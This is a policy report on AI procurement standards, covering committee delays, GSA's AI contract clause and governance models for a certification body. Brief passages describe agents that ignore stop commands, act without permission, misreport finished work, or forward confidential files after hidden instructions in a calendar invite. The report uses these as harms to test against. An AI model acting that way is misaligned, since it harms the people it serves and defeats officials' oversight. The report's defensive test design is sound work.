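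The article gives American employment law as an example of a government filling such a gap. The Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified racial disparities, but it does not define a disparity. Federal agencies defined one in 1978, in guidelines for paper tests. Their rule of thumb is crude, but an outsider can check whether a test meets it. A group's pass rate raises concern if it falls below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, so if 60% of that group passes, every other group's rate should be at least 48%.

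The article also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. It argues that a published limit on errors would have forced an earlier correction. That may be too optimistic, since a parliamentary inquiry also blamed harsh legislation and courts that upheld it for years. A limit would have helped only if somebody had measured the errors and had the power to act on them.

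The claim that vendors' documents will become law under the AI Act is still a prediction, because the duties for most high-risk systems do not yet apply. But the argument is plausible, and it is stronger for buyers than for regulators, because an agency that signs a contract next month without its own definition of "accurate" will accept the vendor's. Waiting for standards may not help much either, because, as Just Security points out, companies on standards committees have an incentive to keep the specifications loose.

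### Why committees are slow

Two pieces of research help explain the delays. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF changed from a mostly academic group into one where companies had a lot of money at stake. Simcoe tracked 2,601 proposals from this period. Those that became standards took an average of 774 days, a little over two years.

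To measure commercial interest, he used the share of email addresses on each committee's mailing list that belonged to companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". But commercially important topics may also be technically harder, which would slow a committee even if its members agreed. To account for this, he compared the standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but nobody has to follow them, so there is little reason to fight over them. He then estimated how much more commercial interest slowed the standards than it slowed these other documents.

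Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to develop a standard. Company participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly 234 extra days, or eight months. The effect was larger where technology was changing fast. Proposals from academics and non-profit organisations took three to six months longer than those from companies, possibly because these groups were less willing or able to make concessions.

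The comparison is clever but imperfect, because authors can turn a proposal that meets resistance into an informational document. Simcoe tried several statistical corrections for this. A bigger problem is that he studied compatibility standards, where companies fight over whose technology is adopted. Companies may fight less over a safety requirement, although a vendor whose product already passes still gains from a strict one. The result for non-profit authors suggests that if a requirements body tries to extend existing standards, its proposals could take longer than a company's.

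Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, ask whether the delay has any benefit. They cite figures from the IEC, whose standards took an average of 87 months to develop in 1991. By 1999, the IEC was developing a fifth of its standards in under three years.

Their paper presents a mathematical model and no data of its own. Two companies each propose a standard, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. Both hold out until one gives in. If a proposal of quality q wins, its sponsor receives W × q and the rival receives L × q. The sponsor's vested interest is v = (W − L) / L, which is zero if the winner and loser gain equally. A company with a better proposal loses more by giving in, so it holds out longer, and the delay results in the better proposal winning.

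The price is proportional to vested interest. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and waiting erodes the value of a standard at a rate r per year, a company holds out for

(v / r) × ln(1 / (1 − q²)) years.

If r is 10% and the proposal is middling (q = 0.5), a company with v = 0.5 holds out for about 17 months, and one with v = 1 holds out for almost three years. These numbers are invented, but the formula follows from the model.

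Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who cannot judge quality but can end the contest by picking a proposal at random. This often works better than letting the companies fight to the end, because most of the weak proposals have dropped out by the time the neutral participant steps in. With the same invented numbers, the best time to step in is after about 17 months if v = 0.5 and after 14 months if v = 1. If delay erodes value five times as fast, which is conceivable for AI agents, the best time for v = 0.5 comes after only three and a half months.

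The neutral participant could be a member with a casting vote, a government agency that must decide by a certain date, or a customer large enough to go ahead without the committee. Common specifications in effect set such a deadline, but the EU responded to the missed deadlines by postponing the duties, which probably taught the committee's members that they could keep arguing. Six agencies are a small customer, but they could set a date after which they will write their own requirement, and stick to that date.

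The model leaves out compromise, which is common in real committees. It also assumes that either proposal is better than no standard. That is reasonable for plugs but less so for safety, because a bad requirement can reassure buyers about a dangerous product. A shared body should therefore keep the deadline but replace the coin toss with a trial of the requirement on real products.

Speeding up standards work can also make it less fair. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to publish some AI standards without a final formal vote if the earlier round of consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from that round would then have to wait for the next version. It describes the measure as exceptional and temporary, but CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes plans to make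 direct publication the default for European standards, with a vote only when the text has changed technically. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure that AI standards work becomes more transparent. A new body that wants to be faster than JTC 21 can expect the same complaints.

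### MOSAIC and Appia

MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), one of two groups formed in 2026 to join up existing standards work, deals with AI security. Its seven founding participants include NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes the problem as ten respected bodies with ten different definitions of "AI risk". The members plan to share their work programmes and agree on definitions of basic terms such as safety and security. OWASP's AI project also contributed a taxonomy that links the terms and controls in different standards.

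MOSAIC's founders say they are not building another framework, and their plans so far are consistent with that. Its taxonomy could save a requirements body weeks of mapping, at least for security. However, MOSAIC has announced no way to make a member withdraw a document that repeats another member's, so it may make the overlap easier to see without reducing it.

The Appia Foundation is more ambitious. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts it, announced in June that Appia would write free, public specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. Some will contain requirements and guidance, and others will help assessors. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists more reusable evidence as one benefit. A company that builds an agent on another company's model could pass along the model maker's evidence and test only what it had added.

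This would help the seven small vendors in the invented case, who cannot afford to test a large model from scratch. But it works better for some requirements than others. Evidence about how a model's maker handles security reports applies to any product that uses the model, while evidence that the model does not reveal personal data may not apply once a vendor connects it to an agency's email system.

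Appia adds a layer, and describes itself as a "connecting layer". It could also reduce vendors' work if buyers accept its specifications in place of their own questionnaires, because vendors could then prepare one set of evidence instead of several. But if each buyer adds Appia to its existing list, vendors will have one more thing to comply with. The same is true of the six agencies' own body, which would do much the same job as Appia.

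The main reason not to leave the job to Appia is its membership. The 13 initial members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, along with industrial firms and companies that sell AI assessment or insurance, but no public agency. Sanchez-Graells's doubts about industry-written standards apply here. The agencies can still adopt individual specifications that are strict enough, as they would clauses from ISO standards, and one of them could try to join.

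### Mapping forty requirements

Suppose the staff of the hypothetical body draft 40 requirements for AI agents and compare each one with the listed standards. All numbers here are invented.

| Subject | Adopted | Profiled | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the vendor manages risk | 13 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Security and access to data | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Logs and human approval | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
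| What the agent does during a task | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| All subjects | 22 | 10 | 8 | 40 |

ISO/IEC 42001 covers most of the first row. Older standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, cover much of the next two. Nearly all the new requirements are about behaviour, such as whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a case file, whether it stops when an official tells it to, and whether it reports a task as finished when it isn't.

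The body does not extend any existing standards in the first round, because the agencies want to buy within a year and a committee would probably take longer. It plans to offer two of its eight new requirements to JTC 21 after testers have used them for a while.

If checking and adopting a clause costs $3,000, writing a profile $15,000, and writing a new requirement with its test $60,000, the whole baseline costs $696,000. Writing all 40 requirements from scratch would cost $2.4 million. The eight new requirements are a fifth of the baseline but 69% of its cost, so the body's specialists should spend most of their time on them.

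The saving depends on the adopted clauses actually matching the draft requirements. The easiest mistake is to match a requirement about the product with a clause about the company. Suppose a reviewer finds that five of the 22 adopted clauses only oblige the vendor to have a policy, while the draft requirements were about what the agent does. Those five become new requirements, and the cost rises by $285,000, to $981,000. The body should still pay for that review, preferably by someone who didn't do the original mapping, because undetected mismatches would leave the certificate covering less than buyers think.

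Some duplication will get through anyway, and vendors will notice it first, most clearly when they have to produce the same evidence twice. Suppose the body asks each vendor for 50 items, and the three large vendors report that their ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have already examined 20 of them. The body can accept the audit report for those 20, provided that the audit covered the product on sale. If the vendors have to rewrite the same risk assessment under different headings, the body should change its headings.

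Another sign of duplication is two tests that always give the same result. One of them may be unnecessary, although ten products are too few to be sure, and the second test may be there to catch a rare failure. If vendors often ask which definition of "incident" applies, the body may have written its own when it could have borrowed one.

The seven small firms need different treatment because they hold no certificates. The body can adopt a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 without requiring the certificate. A firm with 12 employees can show who is responsible for its agent and how it handles complaints without paying for an audit of its whole management system. It still needs access to the clause, and ISO's prices are a nuisance for a firm of that size. Access may become easier in Europe for standards that support EU law, since the Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public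 interest in disclosing them and the Commission now proposes free access. Elsewhere, the body could negotiate a licence for its vendors, or restate the requirement in its own words and note which clause it matches.

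## Writing a charter that limits scope

The six agencies in the invented case start with 40 requirements. That number will grow unless their charter, the founding agreement that defines what the body may do, also controls how new ones are added.

### How scope grows

Shared costs are one reason the scope grows. Suppose a new requirement costs $60,000 to write and test, and the six agencies split the bill equally, paying $10,000 each. An agency then has a reason to propose any requirement worth more than $10,000 to it. If each agency proposes two requirements that are each worth $30,000 to it and nothing to the others, the twelve requirements cost $720,000 and are worth $360,000. Each agency ends up $60,000 worse off. But an agency that withdrew one of its proposals would save $10,000 and give up $30,000, so none does. These figures are invented, and they leave out what the ten vendors would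 spend to comply with all twelve requirements.

Incidents also produce rules. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, fell out with Anthropic over terms that would have let the military use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says the terms would have ended its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, and GSA removed it from its contract programmes. GSA then drafted a clause that would have required contractors to get their AI providers to accept use for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The clause apparently grew out of the military's dispute with one vendor, but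 it would also have covered chatbots that help office staff write emails.

Governments also use purchasing rules to pursue aims that have little to do with the product. In October 2021, the council that writes federal purchasing rules asked for comments on changing them to reduce climate risk, according to Justia's *General Services Administration*, a list of official notices. In February 2025, under a different president, GSA told its contracting officers to remove equal-opportunity clauses from contracts and to disregard vendors' statements about diversity and climate, according to Akin's *DEI Implementation* (2025). A year later, an executive order directed agencies not to do business with contractors whose diversity programmes discriminate by race, and GSA changed its purchasing rules again. A body whose members answer to several governments could expect such reversals from each of them.

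Officials seldom remove requirements, because they may be blamed for the next failure if they delete a rule, but nobody notices if they keep it. GSA did cut back its purchasing rules in 2026, but only after an executive order required agencies to do so. Its senior procurement executive gave GSA's offices 60 days to cancel mandatory policies they had written for themselves, in the memo *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). In September, GSA issued its new AI clause through an update to the same memo.

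### GSA's clause for large language models

GSA posted its first draft on 6 March 2026 in a web page about an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts that agencies across the government can buy from. FedScoop found no public announcement beyond an email to subscribers. GSA gave companies two weeks to comment on the nine-page draft, and extended this to four after they complained.

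GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered more than the security its title suggests. Much of it dealt with data. Vendors could not train models on government data, had to delete it when the contract ended, and had to report incidents within 72 hours. But the draft also required American-made AI and political neutrality, and it barred products from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. If the government asked, vendors also had to follow any AI directive the White House budget office issued during the contract, so they would be agreeing to rules that had not been written yet.

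An agency and a vendor could renegotiate the terms on data, privacy, portability and model updates in an individual order, but not the rules on foreign components and neutrality. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, described the clause as "too many competing agendas forced into a single instrument".

GSA published a second draft on 17 June, this time in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA explained that the subject was complex and that it wanted feedback before acting. ExecutiveGov reports that GSA also asked whether its changes had dealt with the earlier concerns about scope. GSA held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by August.

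On 28 September GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new solicitations on 19 October. The three versions differ as follows:

| | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any contract for "AI capabilities", which GSA did not define | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data, apart from common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and takes in or produces government data |
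| Foreign components | A complete ban | A duty to maximise use of models from US-incorporated companies | A duty to maximise use of US systems protected from foreign government control |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Commercial efforts to ensure truthfulness and neutrality, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of a dogma | A firmer duty to ensure both, without the example | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
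| Duties passed to subcontractors | The contractor answers for whoever provides the AI | Four sets of duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Government's own assessments | At any time, on factors the government chooses, with benchmarks it need not disclose | Much the same | Still on factors the government chooses, with a broader right to suspend use |

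The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, objected early to the ban on foreign components. It pointed out that even American AI companies use cloud services, training data, developers and open-source code from abroad. GSA dropped the ban in June. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the change as a move towards screening foreign ownership according to risk.

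The June draft covered fewer contracts, but the law firm PilieroMazza found that it set far more detailed duties for the contractors it still covered. In its rules on subcontractors, for example, GSA sorted suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers and wrote a companion clause for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would reach companies with no government contract of their own.

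Technology companies at both ends of the supply chain objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia complained that the draft would impose duties on publishers of open models who never see government data. It proposed applying the duties to whoever handles the data, and GSA largely adopted this in September.

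Palantir got less. Contractors are still responsible for models they do not control and must make "best efforts" when they vet subcontractors, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Mondaq (2026) adds that the text still mentions the four kinds of supplier, although GSA deleted the definitions and the companion clauses. Leftover references like these can keep parts of a repealed scheme in effect.

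Nvidia and more than 230 other companies had also defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The September text exempts fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, from the foreign control rules that are passed down to other models. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that models with only their weights published are not exempt.

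The number of systems covered did not shrink at every step either. The June draft exempted language models inside common commercial products, giving a word processor as an example, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The September text expressly includes document and productivity tools, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A word processor with a built-in assistant may therefore be covered again if the assistant counts as a material feature.

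GSA could not drop the unbiased AI principles, because an executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow them. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the June version was stricter than the March one, even without the reference to diversity. In September GSA replaced the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman welcomed the change when she spoke to FedScoop, and thought it showed how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually.

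### What GSA left open

One phrase from March that survived both rounds of comment lets the government assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The last six words make the rest of the list almost irrelevant, because the government can add any factor without amending the contract.

GSA also broadened the suspension penalty. In the earlier drafts, it could suspend a system until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, but in September it gave itself the right to do so "at any time". Vendors did get a cap on decommissioning costs, which cannot exceed 25% of an order's value if the government ends the order because of the vendor's failure.

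Critics worry mainly about political misuse. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She says in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that the phrase could become code for refusing to work with vendors whose content officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an official could still use the vague wording to pressure a vendor, but he considers the final text a better balance because it contains less to misuse.

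GSA's spokesperson replied that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had revised the clause to clarify duties and reduce duplicated work. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, gave a broader defence at the July session, saying that the government must protect people's data and agencies must be able to adopt AI quickly and with confidence (FedScoop, *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say*).

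Neither of them defended the phrase itself, but there is a decent case for it. A buyer should be free to test whatever it pays for. Nobody can list in advance every way an agent might fail, and reopening a contract for each new failure would take months. Undisclosed benchmarks also make it harder for vendors to fit their models to the test.

This argument is good for a single buyer but weaker for a shared body. A vendor that fails on a factor it had never heard of cannot know what to fix, and five agencies would be paying to test a sixth agency's idea. People reading the certificate also couldn't tell what it covered. The body can keep most of the benefit by separating research from certification. It could run exploratory tests on anything and publish the results, but refuse a certificate only when a product fails a requirement the body had already published.

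### Controls to write into the charter

The most important control is a closed list of harms, without an entry for "other factors". In the invented case, the list might have four entries: an agent discloses data it should protect, acts without permission, continues after an official tells it to stop, or gives officials a false account of what it did. Every requirement in the baseline has to help prevent at least one of these harms. The list excludes the vendor's nationality, electricity use and politics, however much some members care about them. Changing the list would require approval from five of the six agencies and three months of public notice.

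A proposal that fits the list still has to pass an entry test. The agency that wants the requirement answers five questions in writing, and the body publishes the answers:

1. Which harm on the list would the requirement reduce, and who would otherwise suffer it?
2. What evidence is there that systems like these cause the harm? An incident counts, and so does a trial that others can repeat. A news story about a different kind of product does not.
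3. Would two testers, working separately, reach the same verdict on the same product? The proposer should bring a draft test and results from at least two products.
4. What would it cost the body, the testers and the smallest vendor, and is the likely reduction in harm worth that much?
5. Does an existing standard already cover it? The one-page justification for new requirements answers this.

One unsatisfactory answer should be enough to send the proposal back.

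The charter can also make proposers pay more of the cost. If the proposing agency pays half of the $60,000 and all six share the rest, its bill rises from $10,000 to $35,000, and it will no longer propose something that is worth only $30,000 to it. On its own, this rule would also discourage proposals that benefit every agency, because each would wait for another to propose them. To avoid this, the body could waive the surcharge when three agencies sponsor a proposal together.

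Expiry dates can remove old requirements, but they achieve little if renewal is a formality. Suppose each requirement lapses after three years unless the members renew it, and they add eight new ones a year. If they renew half of those that come up, an average requirement lasts six years and the baseline settles at about 48 requirements. If they renew 90%, the average life is 30 years and the baseline grows slowly towards 240. The members should repeat the entry test at each renewal, using results from the past three years. If every product passes a requirement, it may be obsolete, or it may be the reason they all pass, so the body could replace the full test with occasional spot checks before dropping the requirement.

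GSA's class deviations have no such date. Under Koses's memo they stay in force until GSA rescinds them or incorporates them into its regulations.

The body should keep the shared baseline separate from requirements that a single agency adds. If the benefits agency wants stricter limits on medical data, it puts them in its own contract and pays for the extra test, and the shared certificate stays the same. Members can handle their governments' political commitments the same way. Otherwise, a member that had to obey a new presidential or ministerial order would have to persuade the other five to adopt the order or leave the body.

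Additions can recreate the original problem, though, if vendors face six private lists. The body could ask agencies to publish their additions in a common format. If three agencies have made much the same addition, it is a natural candidate for the baseline.

Members also need a right to object, but giving each agency a veto would make additions very difficult. If each of the six has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound proposal, and they decide independently, only 53% of sound proposals would pass without an objection (0.9 to the power of six). If it takes two objections to block a proposal, 89% would pass. A single objector could still demand a written answer. Vendors should be able to object that a requirement is unmeasurable or too expensive, but not vote.

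Encouragingly, companies and civil society groups took less than seven months to get GSA to drop a ban, narrow the clause's coverage and rewrite the rules on subcontractors. But GSA could ignore any comment it disliked, and the phrase about "other factors" remains. Objections are more effective if the charter specifies what they can block and on what grounds.

### What a short list can miss

A closed list has a serious weakness because its writers have to guess which risks will matter. A list written for chatbots a few years ago might have concentrated on offensive language and left out unauthorised actions, because chatbots could hardly act then.

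A short list of harms can also leave out people's rights. Under the four harms above, the body could certify a benefits agent that answers letters more slowly when the sender has a foreign name, as long as the agent leaked nothing, stayed within its permissions, stopped when told and reported its work truthfully. The agencies should probably add a fifth harm, treating people differently on grounds that the law forbids. Testers can measure this with pairs of case files that differ only in the name. Some people, including some at the Council on Foreign Relations, would go further and have shared standards cover AI's effects on society. But defining a harm more generally makes it harder to judge whether a particular product passes.

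The charter needs a faster way to add requirements for urgent dangers. Suppose researchers discover that a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation makes several vendors' AI agents forward confidential files. The body's staff could write a temporary requirement within ten days, based on evidence that others have reproduced, and four of the six agencies could approve it. The requirement would lapse after 180 days unless it had passed the full entry test. The body could not renew it by reissuing the same text, because the temporary route would then soon become the normal one.

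If the danger falls outside the list of harms, the agencies would have to amend the list within the same 180 days. Three months of public notice makes that timetable tight, but the deadline forces them to decide whether they want the wider scope permanently.

GSA's class deviation was a fast route, since it put the clause into force before formal rulemaking. If it had a 180-day limit, it would lapse on 17 April 2027, giving GSA a deadline for the rulemaking. By early October, GSA had not announced any dates for that process. A useful rule might lapse under such a limit just because staff were busy, so the body should start the entry test as soon as the temporary requirement takes effect.

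### Two proposals put to the test

Suppose the transport authority proposes a rule that an agent must stop when an official tells it to. The harm this rule addresses is on the list. As evidence, the authority cites a pilot, invented for this example, in which agents sent further messages after a stop command in 5 of 100 trials.

Compliance with the proposal is hard to measure because "stop" is ambiguous. If an agent is halfway through a payment, one tester might want it to finish and another might fail it for doing so. The authority therefore rewrites the requirement so that, within five seconds of the command, the agent must start no new action outside its own workspace and must list any steps it left unfinished. The tester gives the command at random moments in 300 tasks, some of which include a document with instructions to ignore officials. If an agent never fails, the tester can be 95%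 confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below 1%.

Writing the requirement costs $60,000, and testing ten products at $2,000 each adds $20,000 a year. That seems a reasonable price for preventing an agent from sending a thousand wrong letters while an official tries to stop it.

Existing texts nearly cover this requirement. GSA's September clause requires vendors to provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. But a vendor might argue that a stop button satisfies this clause even if it takes two minutes to work, and the European standard on human oversight is still in development. The requirement therefore passes and will expire after three years or when an adequate standard appears, whichever comes first.

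Suppose the tax office proposes that a model must avoid ideological content. A claimant who receives a political lecture with a tax bill has a fair complaint, but political lectures are not among the listed harms. The office could collect evidence by running 1,000 ordinary letters through the agents and counting the lectures, but it would first have to decide what counts as a lecture.

The proposal fails because there is no agreed test for neutrality, and without one nobody can estimate the cost. Testers may disagree about whether a hospital agent's advice on vaccination or contraception is medicine or ideology. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that, under GSA's March draft, a vendor's tests for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, might count as ideological content. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR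 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that contractors using other companies' models cannot guarantee neutrality.

The tax office can keep part of its idea by narrowing it. The tester could ask the same question about a tax rule in 200 pairs of messages, with one message in each pair friendly to the government and the other hostile, and check that the agent gives both senders the same facts. This test is measurable, and it may fit the proposed fifth harm where the law forbids treating people differently because of their opinions, if the office can show that agents do so. Another test could count letters in which the agent volunteers a view on a party or candidate, but the agencies would have to extend the list of harms before adopting it.

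If the tax office is a federal agency, the executive order still applies to it whatever the other five decide. The tax office can write the unbiased AI principles into its own contract and pay for its own assessment. The two cities can then buy the same agent without taking a position on those principles.

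## Choosing who governs and funds the body

A charter works only if the people who run and fund the body have reasons to follow it. The six agencies therefore have to decide who appoints the board, who can overrule it, who funds the body and who can leave it.

The body could be a public agency, like the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It could be a private organization that companies fund and a government agency supervises, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Or companies could run it without supervision, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do with their Standards Authority for Frontier AI ("frontier" means the most capable models).

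| | Public agency (CAISI) | Supervised industry body (FINRA) | Unsupervised industry body (the planned Standards Authority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders | The government | Member firms elect some governors, and the board appoints most of the others | Undecided, but the companies' working group is discussing names |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mostly the member firms | Presumably the founding companies |
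| Who can overrule it | The commerce secretary and the White House | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Nobody outside the industry |
| Who can leave | Any company, since testing is voluntary | Almost no firm that wants to stay in business | Probably any company |

### The public route

A public agency needs no money from vendors, but it depends on the politicians above it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House in October. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center.

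Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since $10 million a year is very little for testing the leading models. But the White House also promotes American AI companies, and the center has stopped publishing results that would let outsiders judge whether its findings are honest. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

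The center could also easily lose its access to models. Companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with it, but no law requires them to continue. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one company finds government testing useful, though OpenAI could change its position after a bad result.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties. According to MeriTalk, the framework she published on 7 October 2026 would have NIST write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and auditors would check that developers met the standards before releasing a model. Developers would have to give testers the access they need and report serious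 incidents. NIST could not do all this on the center's present budget, and the Senate had not advanced any comprehensive AI bill when she published the framework.

Australia announced a similar plan on 10 November. A new regulator would enforce the rules for frontier AI companies, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including keeping models secure, allowing independent evaluation and reporting incidents quickly. The government released the plan on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website.

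Dividing the work this way lets the institute discuss a failed test with a company without also deciding the penalty. However, the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, set the penalties or said what an independent evaluation involves.

The six agencies cannot create a regulator, and both plans concern catastrophic risks more than office errors such as misdirected case files. If either plan became law, agencies in that country could reuse the results on dangerous capabilities and spend their own money on testing how agents do office work.

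### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to sell shares to the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and almost always must also join FINRA. The firm's salespeople take FINRA's exams. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, monitors trading for manipulation and punishes violations. A firm can appeal a punishment to the SEC.

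FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered staff. In 2025 FINRA examined 970 firms under its routine programme, barred 187 people from the industry and expelled one firm.

FINRA's members pay for most of its work. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion for 2026. About two-thirds comes from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on a firm's income, trading and number of staff. Another quarter comes from charges for particular services, such as exams. FINRA must file every new or changed fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay.

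Two of FINRA's financial rules would suit a certification body. It leaves fines out of its budget and ignores them when it sets pay, so its staff have no financial reason to fine more. It also aims to keep at least a year's spending in reserve. A certification body's income and salaries should likewise not depend on how many products pass, and it should have enough savings to survive a dispute with a large payer.

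Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than pay for compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

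FINRA's public governors outnumber those from industry, but this has not settled doubts about the board's independence. The board itself appoints the public governors, and the *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, raises concerns about several of them and proposes replacements. It also points out that the SEC has long recognised that self-regulation can favour the industry.

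FINRA has many member firms, an advantage that an AI body would lack. Its regulatory fees average about $340,000 per firm, so losing one member would barely reduce its income. If three AI companies funded a body equally, any one of them could cut the body's income by a third by leaving.

### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of the funding because skilled staff and large-scale tests are expensive. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

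The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The body would initially develop tests with the companies and later build its own held-out tests. It would update them perhaps every quarter. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt.

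Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board, which federal agency would be in charge, or who would decide when the voluntary period was over. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, but Hassabis's essay does not promise this. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as saying that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but that there must be a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Bengio also called for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

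Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency could act against a company that refused to cooperate. But creating one requires legislation, whereas Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body he proposed to be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

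Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises an organisation that writes reliability standards for the power grid, which contradicts Kahn's explanation for the choice, that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulators. Congress could therefore put an AI body under an agency with more technical knowledge than a markets regulator.

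### The planned Standards Authority

The federal plan stalled, and the companies went ahead without it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

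The authority was still a plan with a provisional name when Stan (2026) described it on 28 September in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, although some accounts treat it as if it already exists. Nobody had said what enforcement powers it would have. The Associated Press did not mention it in its long article on AI testing in November. A buyer should therefore treat it as a proposal until it publishes a charter and names someone who runs it.

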